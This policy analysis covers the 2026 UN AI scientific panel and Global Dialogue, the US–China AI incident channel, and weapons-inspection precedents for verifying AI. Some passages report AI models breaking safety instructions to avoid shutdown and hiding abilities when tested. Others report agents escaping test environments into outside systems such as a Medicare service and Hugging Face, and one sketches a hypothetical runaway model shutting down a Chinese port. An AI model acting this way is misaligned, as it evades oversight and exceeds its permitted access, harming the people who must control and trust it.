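In February 2026 Guterres sent the Assembly his list of 40 names, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members cast no vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

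The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind", calling the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay. Ukraine supported the panel but had reservations about Russia's nominee, who it said had close links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

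The American objection fits the resolution badly, because the panel cannot regulate anything and the United States does not have to supply information, admit anyone or change a law. Two Americans sit on the panel, as many as the rules allow. Washington could also have objected earlier. The American delegation let the AI resolution through when the Assembly created the panel, though it was plainly willing to vote alone. That same day, it cast the only vote against a routine resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records.

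The US position hardened within a month, when Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI at the Security Council. The US probably objected to what the panel might lead to. A government finds it harder to argue against rules on a risk once an official body of scientists has found that risk to be serious.

### The first report

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months of work according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). A full report is due in 2027. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers topics from farming to deepfakes. On frontier AI, the panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and growing evidence that agents already do. In laboratory tests, models had broken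 safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a model could hide a dangerous ability during a test, either on its own initiative or because a person had told it to.

The experts had firm evidence on hacking. Within a few weeks in spring 2026, new models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

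They were much less sure about biology. They found that AI is gradually lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use engineered pathogens, but that the size of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic "remain poorly understood".

The members affirmed broad agreement with the findings, though none had to endorse every point. Chinese, Russian and American experts have now put their names to warnings about loss of control over AI. In a press release (United Nations, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, went a little further, saying that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

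#### What the panel could not see

The panel drew on announcements by Anthropic and Mozilla for its findings on hacking. Both accounts may well be accurate, but the panel could not independently check them.

It found that governments are not much better placed to assess AI models. Some laws require companies to disclose information, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and developers design most of the tests. Without independent assessment of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance that a model is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill". This weakens any promise by governments to share evaluation results with one another, because most of the test data they have is what developers chose to give them.

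The panel described some remedies. Trusted evaluators could look for signs of dishonesty inside a closed model if its developer gave them deeper access. Developers could release anonymised data on how people use their models, though no common standard exists for doing so. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already run incident databases that do not depend on developers, and the panel noted that expanding such databases would follow the practice of other high-risk industries.

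The panel could not determine which rules work. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments, and found that their effects are rarely measured. Because of the military exclusion, the panel also lacked some of the most relevant government knowledge, since security agencies do much of the testing for hacking and weapons risks.

The co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. Two passages still come close. The panel wrote that AI agents represent a change that "demands action", and that a UN platform would be a promising place for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. A government could quote either passage to accuse the panel of exceeding its mandate.

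### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. By either count, more countries were represented than at any of the AI summits.

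The co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's new Global Mechanism on cyber conduct, and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary. Participants broadly agreed that AI holds promise if its opportunities are weighed against its risks, that gaps in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment, that human rights, and children especially, need protection, and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

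The four do not include evaluation, incident reporting or human oversight, although oversight was part of one of the meeting's themes. The closest wording, "inclusive and interoperable approaches" to governance, could cover shared testing methods, but no government has to read it that way.

Costa Rica asked for minimum compatibility between countries in terminology, risk classification, testing and incident reporting. Its speaker warned that respect for national context "must not become an excuse" for systems that cannot compare evidence or recognise one another's safeguards, according to a United Nations transcript. Countries could still introduce the measures at their own pace and keep their own legal priorities. The proposal answers the sovereignty objection well, because each government would run its own tests and only the format of the results would be common.

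eTrade for all, a development partnership, recorded a call for help with evaluations and incident reporting for developing countries. Urvashi Aneja, who runs an Indian research group called Digital Futures Lab, told the meeting that a "lack of oversight capacity" was one of the least-discussed divides in AI. A government without anyone who can test a model gains little from a right to see the results.

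*Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, describes a side event at which researchers presented a study of eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China, the EU and India. The researchers found common ground on testing before release, protecting model weights and reporting incidents. But governments are taking or considering these measures at home, and similar domestic rules do not oblige anyone to share the resulting information with a foreign government.

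#### Why there was no negotiated text

Governments had settled this a year earlier in resolution 79/325. They asked the co-chairs of each Dialogue to draft a summary, and left intergovernmental consultations to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Those consultations are supposed to produce "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact.

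A summary has advantages for everyone because two people can write it, no delegation can block it, and no government is responsible for its contents. The lack of government responsibility is also a weakness, because Costa Rica cannot hold another country to a summary that country never approved. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed that the Dialogue work towards a sequenced roadmap for governing AI. By November, the center was advising the new co-chairs in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

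### What governments wanted

The written consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The governments' priority is understandable, since most UN members are developing countries that buy AI from abroad. But a country that trains its own people to evaluate AI builds capacity and improves safety.

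Developing countries spoke mainly through the Group of 77 and China, their negotiating bloc at the UN. When the Assembly created the two bodies, the bloc named sovereignty, equity and transparency as its principles and asked for a full part in shaping AI governance. It also wanted help with the technology, but did not ask for power to check on the countries that build frontier models. Its equality objection has therefore been met in Geneva without anyone accepting an obligation, and the 2027 consultations will show whether the bloc's members want such obligations.

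China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. At the Security Council in September 2025 it warned against rule-making by a "club of wealthy nations", and in February 2026 it asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. CSIS argues that Beijing sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership and win influence. That may be true, but developing countries were complaining about rule-making by wealthy nations before China did.

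China has worked on evaluation more through standards than through the Dialogue. During the same week in Geneva, a state-backed Chinese academy launched an initiative to pool evaluation methods and benchmarks from around the world. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how China has organised itself to influence standards bodies while Western executives have neglected them. Common benchmarks would suit China because they would shape how everyone tests models without giving outsiders access to Chinese laboratories.

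The EU cares most about the panel's scientific independence. In Geneva its representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. In February the United Kingdom asked that the panel publish its procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. Publishing these procedures would make the findings easier to defend against governments that dislike them.

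The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Washington has put more effort into Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI that it launched in December 2025. The partnership had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026.

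### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit later that year. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, less than two weeks after the Geneva meeting, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organization, which will likely have its headquarters in the city.

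Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation that will help countries build their own AI. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues were unimpressed, noting that the signatories were mainly large emerging economies, with no Western and few African participants. One view was that it was more about appearances than clear commitments. Some thought China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open models.

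China has more control over the organisation's design than over any UN body. If Beijing wanted international testing or incident reporting and objected only to Western control of it, the organisation would be a natural place to start. Instead, Beijing's public case for it has been about access and development. Similarly, the United States has not used Pax Silica to offer its partners any right to check American models.

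### Shared facts, or a safe thing to agree to?

The hopeful view is that a body without powers can establish the facts that later obligations depend on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does no research and does not prescribe policy. It published its first assessment in 1990, and two years later governments agreed to a climate convention that requires them to report their emissions. The UN's committee on atomic radiation, created in 1955, collected data on fallout in the years before a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, suggests a similar role for the Dialogue. It argues smaller coalitions could agree on comparable risk categories, evaluation methods and incident reports, even though the UN cannot bind the United States or China.

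*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that international cooperation on aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance began with narrow, practical measures. This is a good argument for starting with incident reporting or shared testing, but a weaker one for the panel, which does neither.

The climate and radiation precedents also differ from AI in who can gather the evidence. Any country can measure carbon dioxide in its own air, and fallout from a Soviet test landed in other countries, where scientists could collect it. The most important evidence about an unreleased model is on its developer's computers. Outsiders can freely test models with public weights, but the most capable models are closed. The panel can therefore tell governments what is publicly known about frontier AI, but the facts a duty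 would have to cover remain private.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow, but it makes the findings difficult for them to disown. No government had to approve the AI panel's report, which protected the panel's independence but made the report easier to ignore.

Sceptics think that governments accepted the panel and the Dialogue because neither could constrain them. The drafting history supports this. Negotiators widened the military exclusion, left out access to data, postponed intergovernmental consultations until the second meeting and arranged to review both mandates soon afterwards. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) points out that researchers had already documented most of the harms under discussion, so a lack of facts was not what held governments back. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general,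 told a panel in Geneva that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

The American vote complicates this explanation, because the United States objected even to a body that could not constrain it. But the sceptics are largely right about why the others agreed. Those reasons do not settle what the panel can become. The resolution does not forbid the panel to ask companies or governments for unpublished test results, and the panel could list those that refused in its next report. This would require no inspectors or new powers, and it would show whether the "goodwill" the panel described extends beyond a developer's own government.

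### The verdict

China and Russia let the resolution pass and voted for the panel's members. The resolution places no obligations on them for verification, incident reporting or evaluation, so their commitment is empty. China's requests for more capacity-building would not add obligations, because they concern the panel's research topics rather than disclosure by China.

The United States also let the resolution pass, but then refused to endorse the panel's membership, citing sovereignty. It was the most open of the three about its position, but neither its refusal nor the others' support has so far affected what each country must reveal about its frontier models.

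## Reporting AI incidents: the US–China channel

The United States and China, which build most of the leading frontier models, have agreed to warn each other directly when something goes wrong. Each announced the agreement in a few lines in September 2026. A warning channel requires much less of a state than an inspection does, so it is a good test of how much the two countries will tell each other.

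### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024), they agreed to discuss areas of concern and share their domestic approaches to AI risks. They issued no joint statement. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials about American restrictions on technology.

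The delegations also saw the purpose of the talks differently. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them as specialised risk management. China saw them more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as climate talks had done before.

The main result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was easy to say, because the United States had already made it policy and no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. The statement does not mention the software that warns a president of incoming missiles, so a president could abide by it and still launch because an AI system had mistaken a satellite for a warhead.

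Formal talks then stopped until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Before the trip, American officials said they wanted to see whether the two countries should open a channel on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Trump said they had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). He did not explain what those guardrails were.

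The dialogue resumed in September as part of the trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, terms that diplomats usually use for polite disagreement. A few days later Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026). On 24 September Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

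Trump's remark and the plan for a line are compatible. A promise to report accidents does not restrict what anyone may build.

### One agreement, two announcements

When the visit ended, the two governments published separate accounts, which the technology site ChinaTechNews quotes side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and put the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments said the countries had agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

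"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the term does not appear in the Chinese text. The difference probably doesn't affect what the channel covers, but it suggests that the two sides had no agreed text to publish, so neither can hold the other to a particular wording.

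Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to describing a duty to report. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that, by his account, notice should be swift and each government would report on its own models. China's public summary did not include the exchange on testing, so that part remains an American expectation.

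#### Did the November round take place?

There is no clear public sign that it did. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen two days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention a round of the dialogue or a working channel. Trump told Fox News the same day that both leaders wanted reasonable safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which cites Reuters.

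Officials may have met quietly, as the September exchange took place within other talks. But the two governments publicise meetings they want people to know about. China's commerce ministry announced in Shenzhen that the new US–China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### What a working channel needs

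A telephone line needs two numbers, but an incident channel needs a good deal more if it is to carry bad news.

| Requirement | What the governments have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents"; in Bessent's account, those involving the notifying government's own models | Whether theft of a model, criminal misuse, military systems or near misses count |
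| Threshold | Serious, according to Bessent | Who decides what is serious, and by what measure |
| Deadline | Swift notice, according to Bessent | Any number of hours |
| Someone to answer | Nothing | Which office, at what hours and in which language |
| What follows a notice | Nothing | Whether the recipient may ask questions and expect replies |
| Protection of information | Nothing | Who may see a notice, and whether the recipient may use it against the sender |

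The governments may have settled some of these points in private, and a few, such as the telephone numbers, should stay private. But they should publish the definition of an incident, because companies have to know what to report to their own governments.

Defining an incident would probably cause the most argument. If thieves copied the weights of an American model, the US government would be unlikely to report it to Beijing, since it would suspect that Beijing had them. China would be equally reluctant to report that an AI system in its navy had failed. The easiest case to agree on is an accident with a commercial model, such as a model hacking its way out of a test. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

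The current talks grew out of trade negotiations, and their leading American spokesman is the Treasury secretary. This has given the negotiators access to both presidents, but it also ties the talks to the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Tariff negotiators are not the obvious people to take an emergency call about an AI model attacking a power company.

Protecting information is harder because the channel would be useful to intelligence services. Former American officials argued in July that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. That is a good argument for the talks in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting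 with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

The United States and China can discuss AI risks before they trust each other. Brookings (2026) says that mutual interest has sustained its long-running unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts, because both governments see that AI could make unintended escalation more likely. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, points out that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official dialogue and has left the United States to shape many of the proposed items.

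### The nuclear accident convention

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days. It made a brief announcement on 28 April, after fallout carried in by workers had set off radiation alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. China, Russia and the United States are all parties.

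The convention is binding and covers most of the requirements in the table. A state must notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the nature, time and exact location of the accident. It must supply specified technical data, update them, and respond promptly to requests for more. Its contact point must be available at all hours. The recipient must keep confidential anything the sender provides in confidence.

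The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident lets the state that had the accident judge whether it is serious enough to report. The state must report when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, but the convention sets no numerical threshold for that significance. The duty doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would report them voluntarily.

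A case from 2017 shows how much discretion this leaves governments. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, and French scientists traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals. Suspicion fell on Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex, but Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no government ever gave notice of a release. Because the levels in Europe were harmless, Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify its neighbours even if the material came from Mayak.

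Other governments knew that something had happened at Chernobyl because the wind carried radioactive fallout to them. An AI accident may leave no evidence abroad, so a convention with the same wording would work less well for AI than for reactors. It would still improve on what the two governments have announced. The 1986 convention also shows that none of the three powers objects in principle to a legal duty to report its own accidents.

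### Hotlines that go unanswered

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and operators have exchanged test messages on it every hour since. In 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, staffed around the clock, mainly to carry routine arms control notices. They extended the centers' role to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centers' link to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny that it had interfered.

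China and the United States have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In August 2022, China suspended several military channels to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China restored the suspended channels only after the presidents met in November 2023.

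China has a coherent reason to leave crisis lines unanswered. Its strategists argue that the lines make American patrols near China's coast safer and so encourage them. Refusing a call is also a way of showing anger. Many analysts add that Chinese officers are not allowed to speak for their government until the party leadership has decided what to say, which can take longer than the crisis.

The argument about patrols applies less well to AI, because a Chinese company is as likely to have an accident as an American one. But a serious incident would probably happen at a time of suspicion, when Beijing has tended to stop answering. Regular use might help, since officials find it harder to ignore a line they use every week. The UN's cyber contact directory sends its contacts test messages, but neither government has mentioned testing the AI channel. In September the two governments also agreed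 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### The cyber agreement of 2015

The two countries have tried something similar before. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its companies. They also promised timely responses to each other's requests for help with cybercrime, ministerial meetings twice a year, and a hotline for problems with those requests.

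Theft did decline. FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China, and found that the number of networks they had broken into fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye gave other possible causes, including reforms of the Chinese military and public exposure of its hackers. Sceptics think the work moved from the army to more careful hackers at the Ministry of State Security.

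By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement, and prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology service companies. China denied the accusations. A law enforcement dialogue had replaced the ministerial meetings, but it lapsed after meeting in October 2017.

The agreement may have helped for a year or two. Private companies could count the thefts because they took place on American networks, an advantage the AI channel lacks. Even so, the two governments never agreed on whether China had kept its word. If a Chinese laboratory failed to report an accident on its own servers, Americans would have no incident on their own networks to count.

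The 2015 hotline depended on victims asking for help, and victims usually know when they need it. Bessent describes the 2026 channel as relying instead on disclosure by the government responsible for the model.

### Reports that governments already collect

A government can share only what it knows about AI incidents, and most of that information has to come from companies. Several governments now require companies to report incidents.

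| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's cyber incident measures, in force since November 2025 | Damage to networks or data above set levels, such as a loss of 5 million yuan or a leak of a million people's personal data | Four hours for most operators, one hour for critical infrastructure | Provincial or sector authorities, which pass grave cases up to Beijing |
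| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm linked to one of the most powerful general-purpose models, or a serious security breach such as the theft of its weights | Two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted, five for a security breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

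Russia also requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, to a centre run by its security service, the FSB.

China's rule requires the fastest reporting and gets information to the central government, so in those respects it could already supply an international channel. But it covers damage to networks, so a Chinese company whose model tried and failed to copy itself to another server would have no damage to report. Under the rule, Beijing also learns mostly about attacks on China, whereas Washington would want to hear about Chinese models that cause problems elsewhere.

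California's law requires more useful information about the models themselves, and it covers the most important companies, several of which are based in the state. Its clause on deception is unusual because it applies even when nobody has been harmed. But a 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for a warning. The reports go to a state office, which can choose whether to forward them to the federal government. The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws without creating an equivalent federal duty to report.

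The European code is the best template of the three. It sets deadlines by type of incident and treats the theft of model weights as urgent in itself. However, the EU is not part of the US–China channel. If an American model sold in Europe caused a disaster, the EU's AI Office could have a legal right to a report that the White House could only request.

The United States and China could each fix their own side of the channel unilaterally. Congress could require laboratories to tell a federal office within hours when a model escapes their control, and China could extend its cyber incident rule, which covers damaged networks, to dangerous behaviour by models. Neither change would give foreigners access to any information, so no sovereignty objection applies. If neither government makes such a change, that will be better evidence of how seriously they take the channel than further announcements.

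### A runaway model in Ningbo

Smaller incidents have already been reported. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government Medicare statistics service during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Tsinghua CISS mentions a report that another OpenAI agent escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

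Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco is training an unreleased model on hacking exercises. An engineer has misconfigured the test environment, and the model reaches the Internet. It mistakes a container terminal in Ningbo for part of the exercise, breaks into the system that directs the cranes, and shuts it down.

The terminal is critical infrastructure, so it has to report the attack to its regulator and the police within an hour. The regulator then informs Beijing. By mid-morning, Chinese officials know that a skilled attack from American servers has closed a major port, but they do not know that an AI carried it out on its own.

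The laboratory's engineers notice some hours later and stop the model. California's law may not require them to report the incident, because nobody has died and the damage is far below the law's catastrophic threshold (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage). Under the White House accord of September, the company's board receives a report in due course. Most companies would probably call the FBI anyway, if only on their lawyers' advice, but until the company does so, Washington has nothing to send through the channel.

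If Beijing uses the channel to ask about an incident, the American official who responds will have heard nothing about it. An honest "we don't know" would sound like a cover story. Bessent's account of the agreement does not specify whether the victim may ask questions or whether the other side must answer them.

Suppose instead that the company calls quickly and the government decides the incident is serious. To be useful, the government's notice to China has to give the time, the servers, the method of entry and anything the model left behind. The company would worry that these details reveal how well its unreleased model can hack. American intelligence agencies would worry about that too, and about confirming which weaknesses Chinese ports have. They might well cut the notice down to a sentence saying the incident was an accident.

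A fuller notice would be worth its drawbacks, because Chinese engineers could check its times and addresses against the terminal's own logs and find that the account was at least consistent with them. The logs would not prove that nobody had given the order. A spy agency caught in the act could claim that its software had escaped from a test, and verifying that claim would require access to the laboratory's records. But officials deciding that afternoon whether to retaliate would have a reason to wait.

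The channel could therefore do the most good when an accident crosses the border and the least when it stays inside one country. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model for a night and recovered it without damage, Beijing could keep the incident secret from Washington. Reports of such near misses may be the most valuable, since they could warn the other country's laboratories before the same failure does harm there.

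### What the three governments have taken on

China and the United States have agreed to set up a channel, but there is no public evidence yet that it works. Their commitment on incident reporting is empty because no published text specifies what either country must report, to whom or by when. Bessent's account comes closer to a duty, but it is one government's description and leaves each side to decide what is serious. This assessment could change quickly if the two countries publish a definition, or if either country uses the channel and says so publicly.

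The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons also commits neither country to any particular conduct. It only affirms a need, and nobody has the right to check what either country does. The United States expects the two countries to exchange testing methods, but China has not publicly confirmed this. Neither country has asked the other to accept verification.

Neither the United States nor China raised a sovereignty objection to the channel. On the way to the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. China still wants the UN to be the main forum, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A bilateral channel is compatible with both positions because it creates no authority above either state. The two countries could add a definition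 of a reportable incident, a reporting deadline and a duty officer without creating such an authority.

Russia is not part of the channel, and it has neither accepted nor refused to join because nobody has publicly proposed including it. In 2013 it agreed to a more specific arrangement with the United States for cyber incidents, and the 2016 warning shows that the line worked. Like China and the United States, it is also obliged to report nuclear accidents that threaten its neighbours, and the ruthenium case suggests how it might use the same discretion in reporting AI incidents.

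## Inspecting weapons plants and data centres

China, Russia and the United States have not always put sovereignty ahead of inspection. All three accepted inspection for chemical weapons, and foreign inspectors have visited their military and industrial sites since the late 1990s. By contrast, the US–China incident channel would carry only what each government chose to report, and the UN cyber talks never gave anyone the job of checking compliance.

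All three ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, the year it took effect, and 193 states now belong to it. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The treaty bans developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and members must destroy any they have (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*).

### Routine inspection

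Each member declares its chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that handle chemicals a weapons programme could use. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. Inspectors monitored the destruction of both stocks. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. China declared former production sites but no stocks of its own. Inspectors also monitor the destruction of shells that the Japanese army abandoned in China.

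The rules for civilian plants are the closest to what AI would need, because the same product can be useful or deadly. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must be declared, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes can be inspected. Inspectors give five days' notice and stay for up to a day, comparing the plant with its declaration and looking for signs of banned production. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year across plants of this type and the least sensitive type combined.

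These limits protect companies from constant disruption. But a government could still make weapons at a site it never declared.

### Challenge inspection

The treaty deals with secret sites through challenge inspections. Any member can request one at any facility in another member's territory, "declared or undeclared", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre. The accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an abusive request, but only within 12 hours and with a three-quarters majority, which means 31 votes. In the consensus bodies that discuss cyber operations and autonomous weapons, a single state can block a decision.

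The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the timetable. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. The two sides may argue over the exact boundary of the site, but the host must let the inspectors into the requested area within 108 hours of their arrival. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours to inspect, unless both sides agree to more.

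A guilty government could move a lot of equipment in 108 hours, or four and a half days, so the treaty has inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site. Chemical weapons can also leave evidence that lasts for years. In 1992 scientists found traces of mustard gas and sarin in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq, four years after an attack. A data centre could wipe its disks in an afternoon and leave no comparable evidence.

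### Managed access

Governments accepted such an intrusive rule because it came with managed access, which lets the host shield anything unrelated to chemical weapons. British officials developed the idea in the late 1980s by holding practice inspections at their own military sites.

Under the annex, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way.

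Confidential information also has legal protection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that the annex on confidential information binds members as firmly as the main text. Hosts also send escorts with the inspectors. Guidance from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells escorts to protect a plant's confidential information and clear up the inspectors' doubts.

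Arms control inspectors had used the same principle on missiles. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from outside the canister, without seeing the warhead's design.

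### Why nobody has used challenge inspection

No government has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The OPCW (2025) was still reporting on its readiness to carry one out, as its members have asked it to do since the early 2000s.

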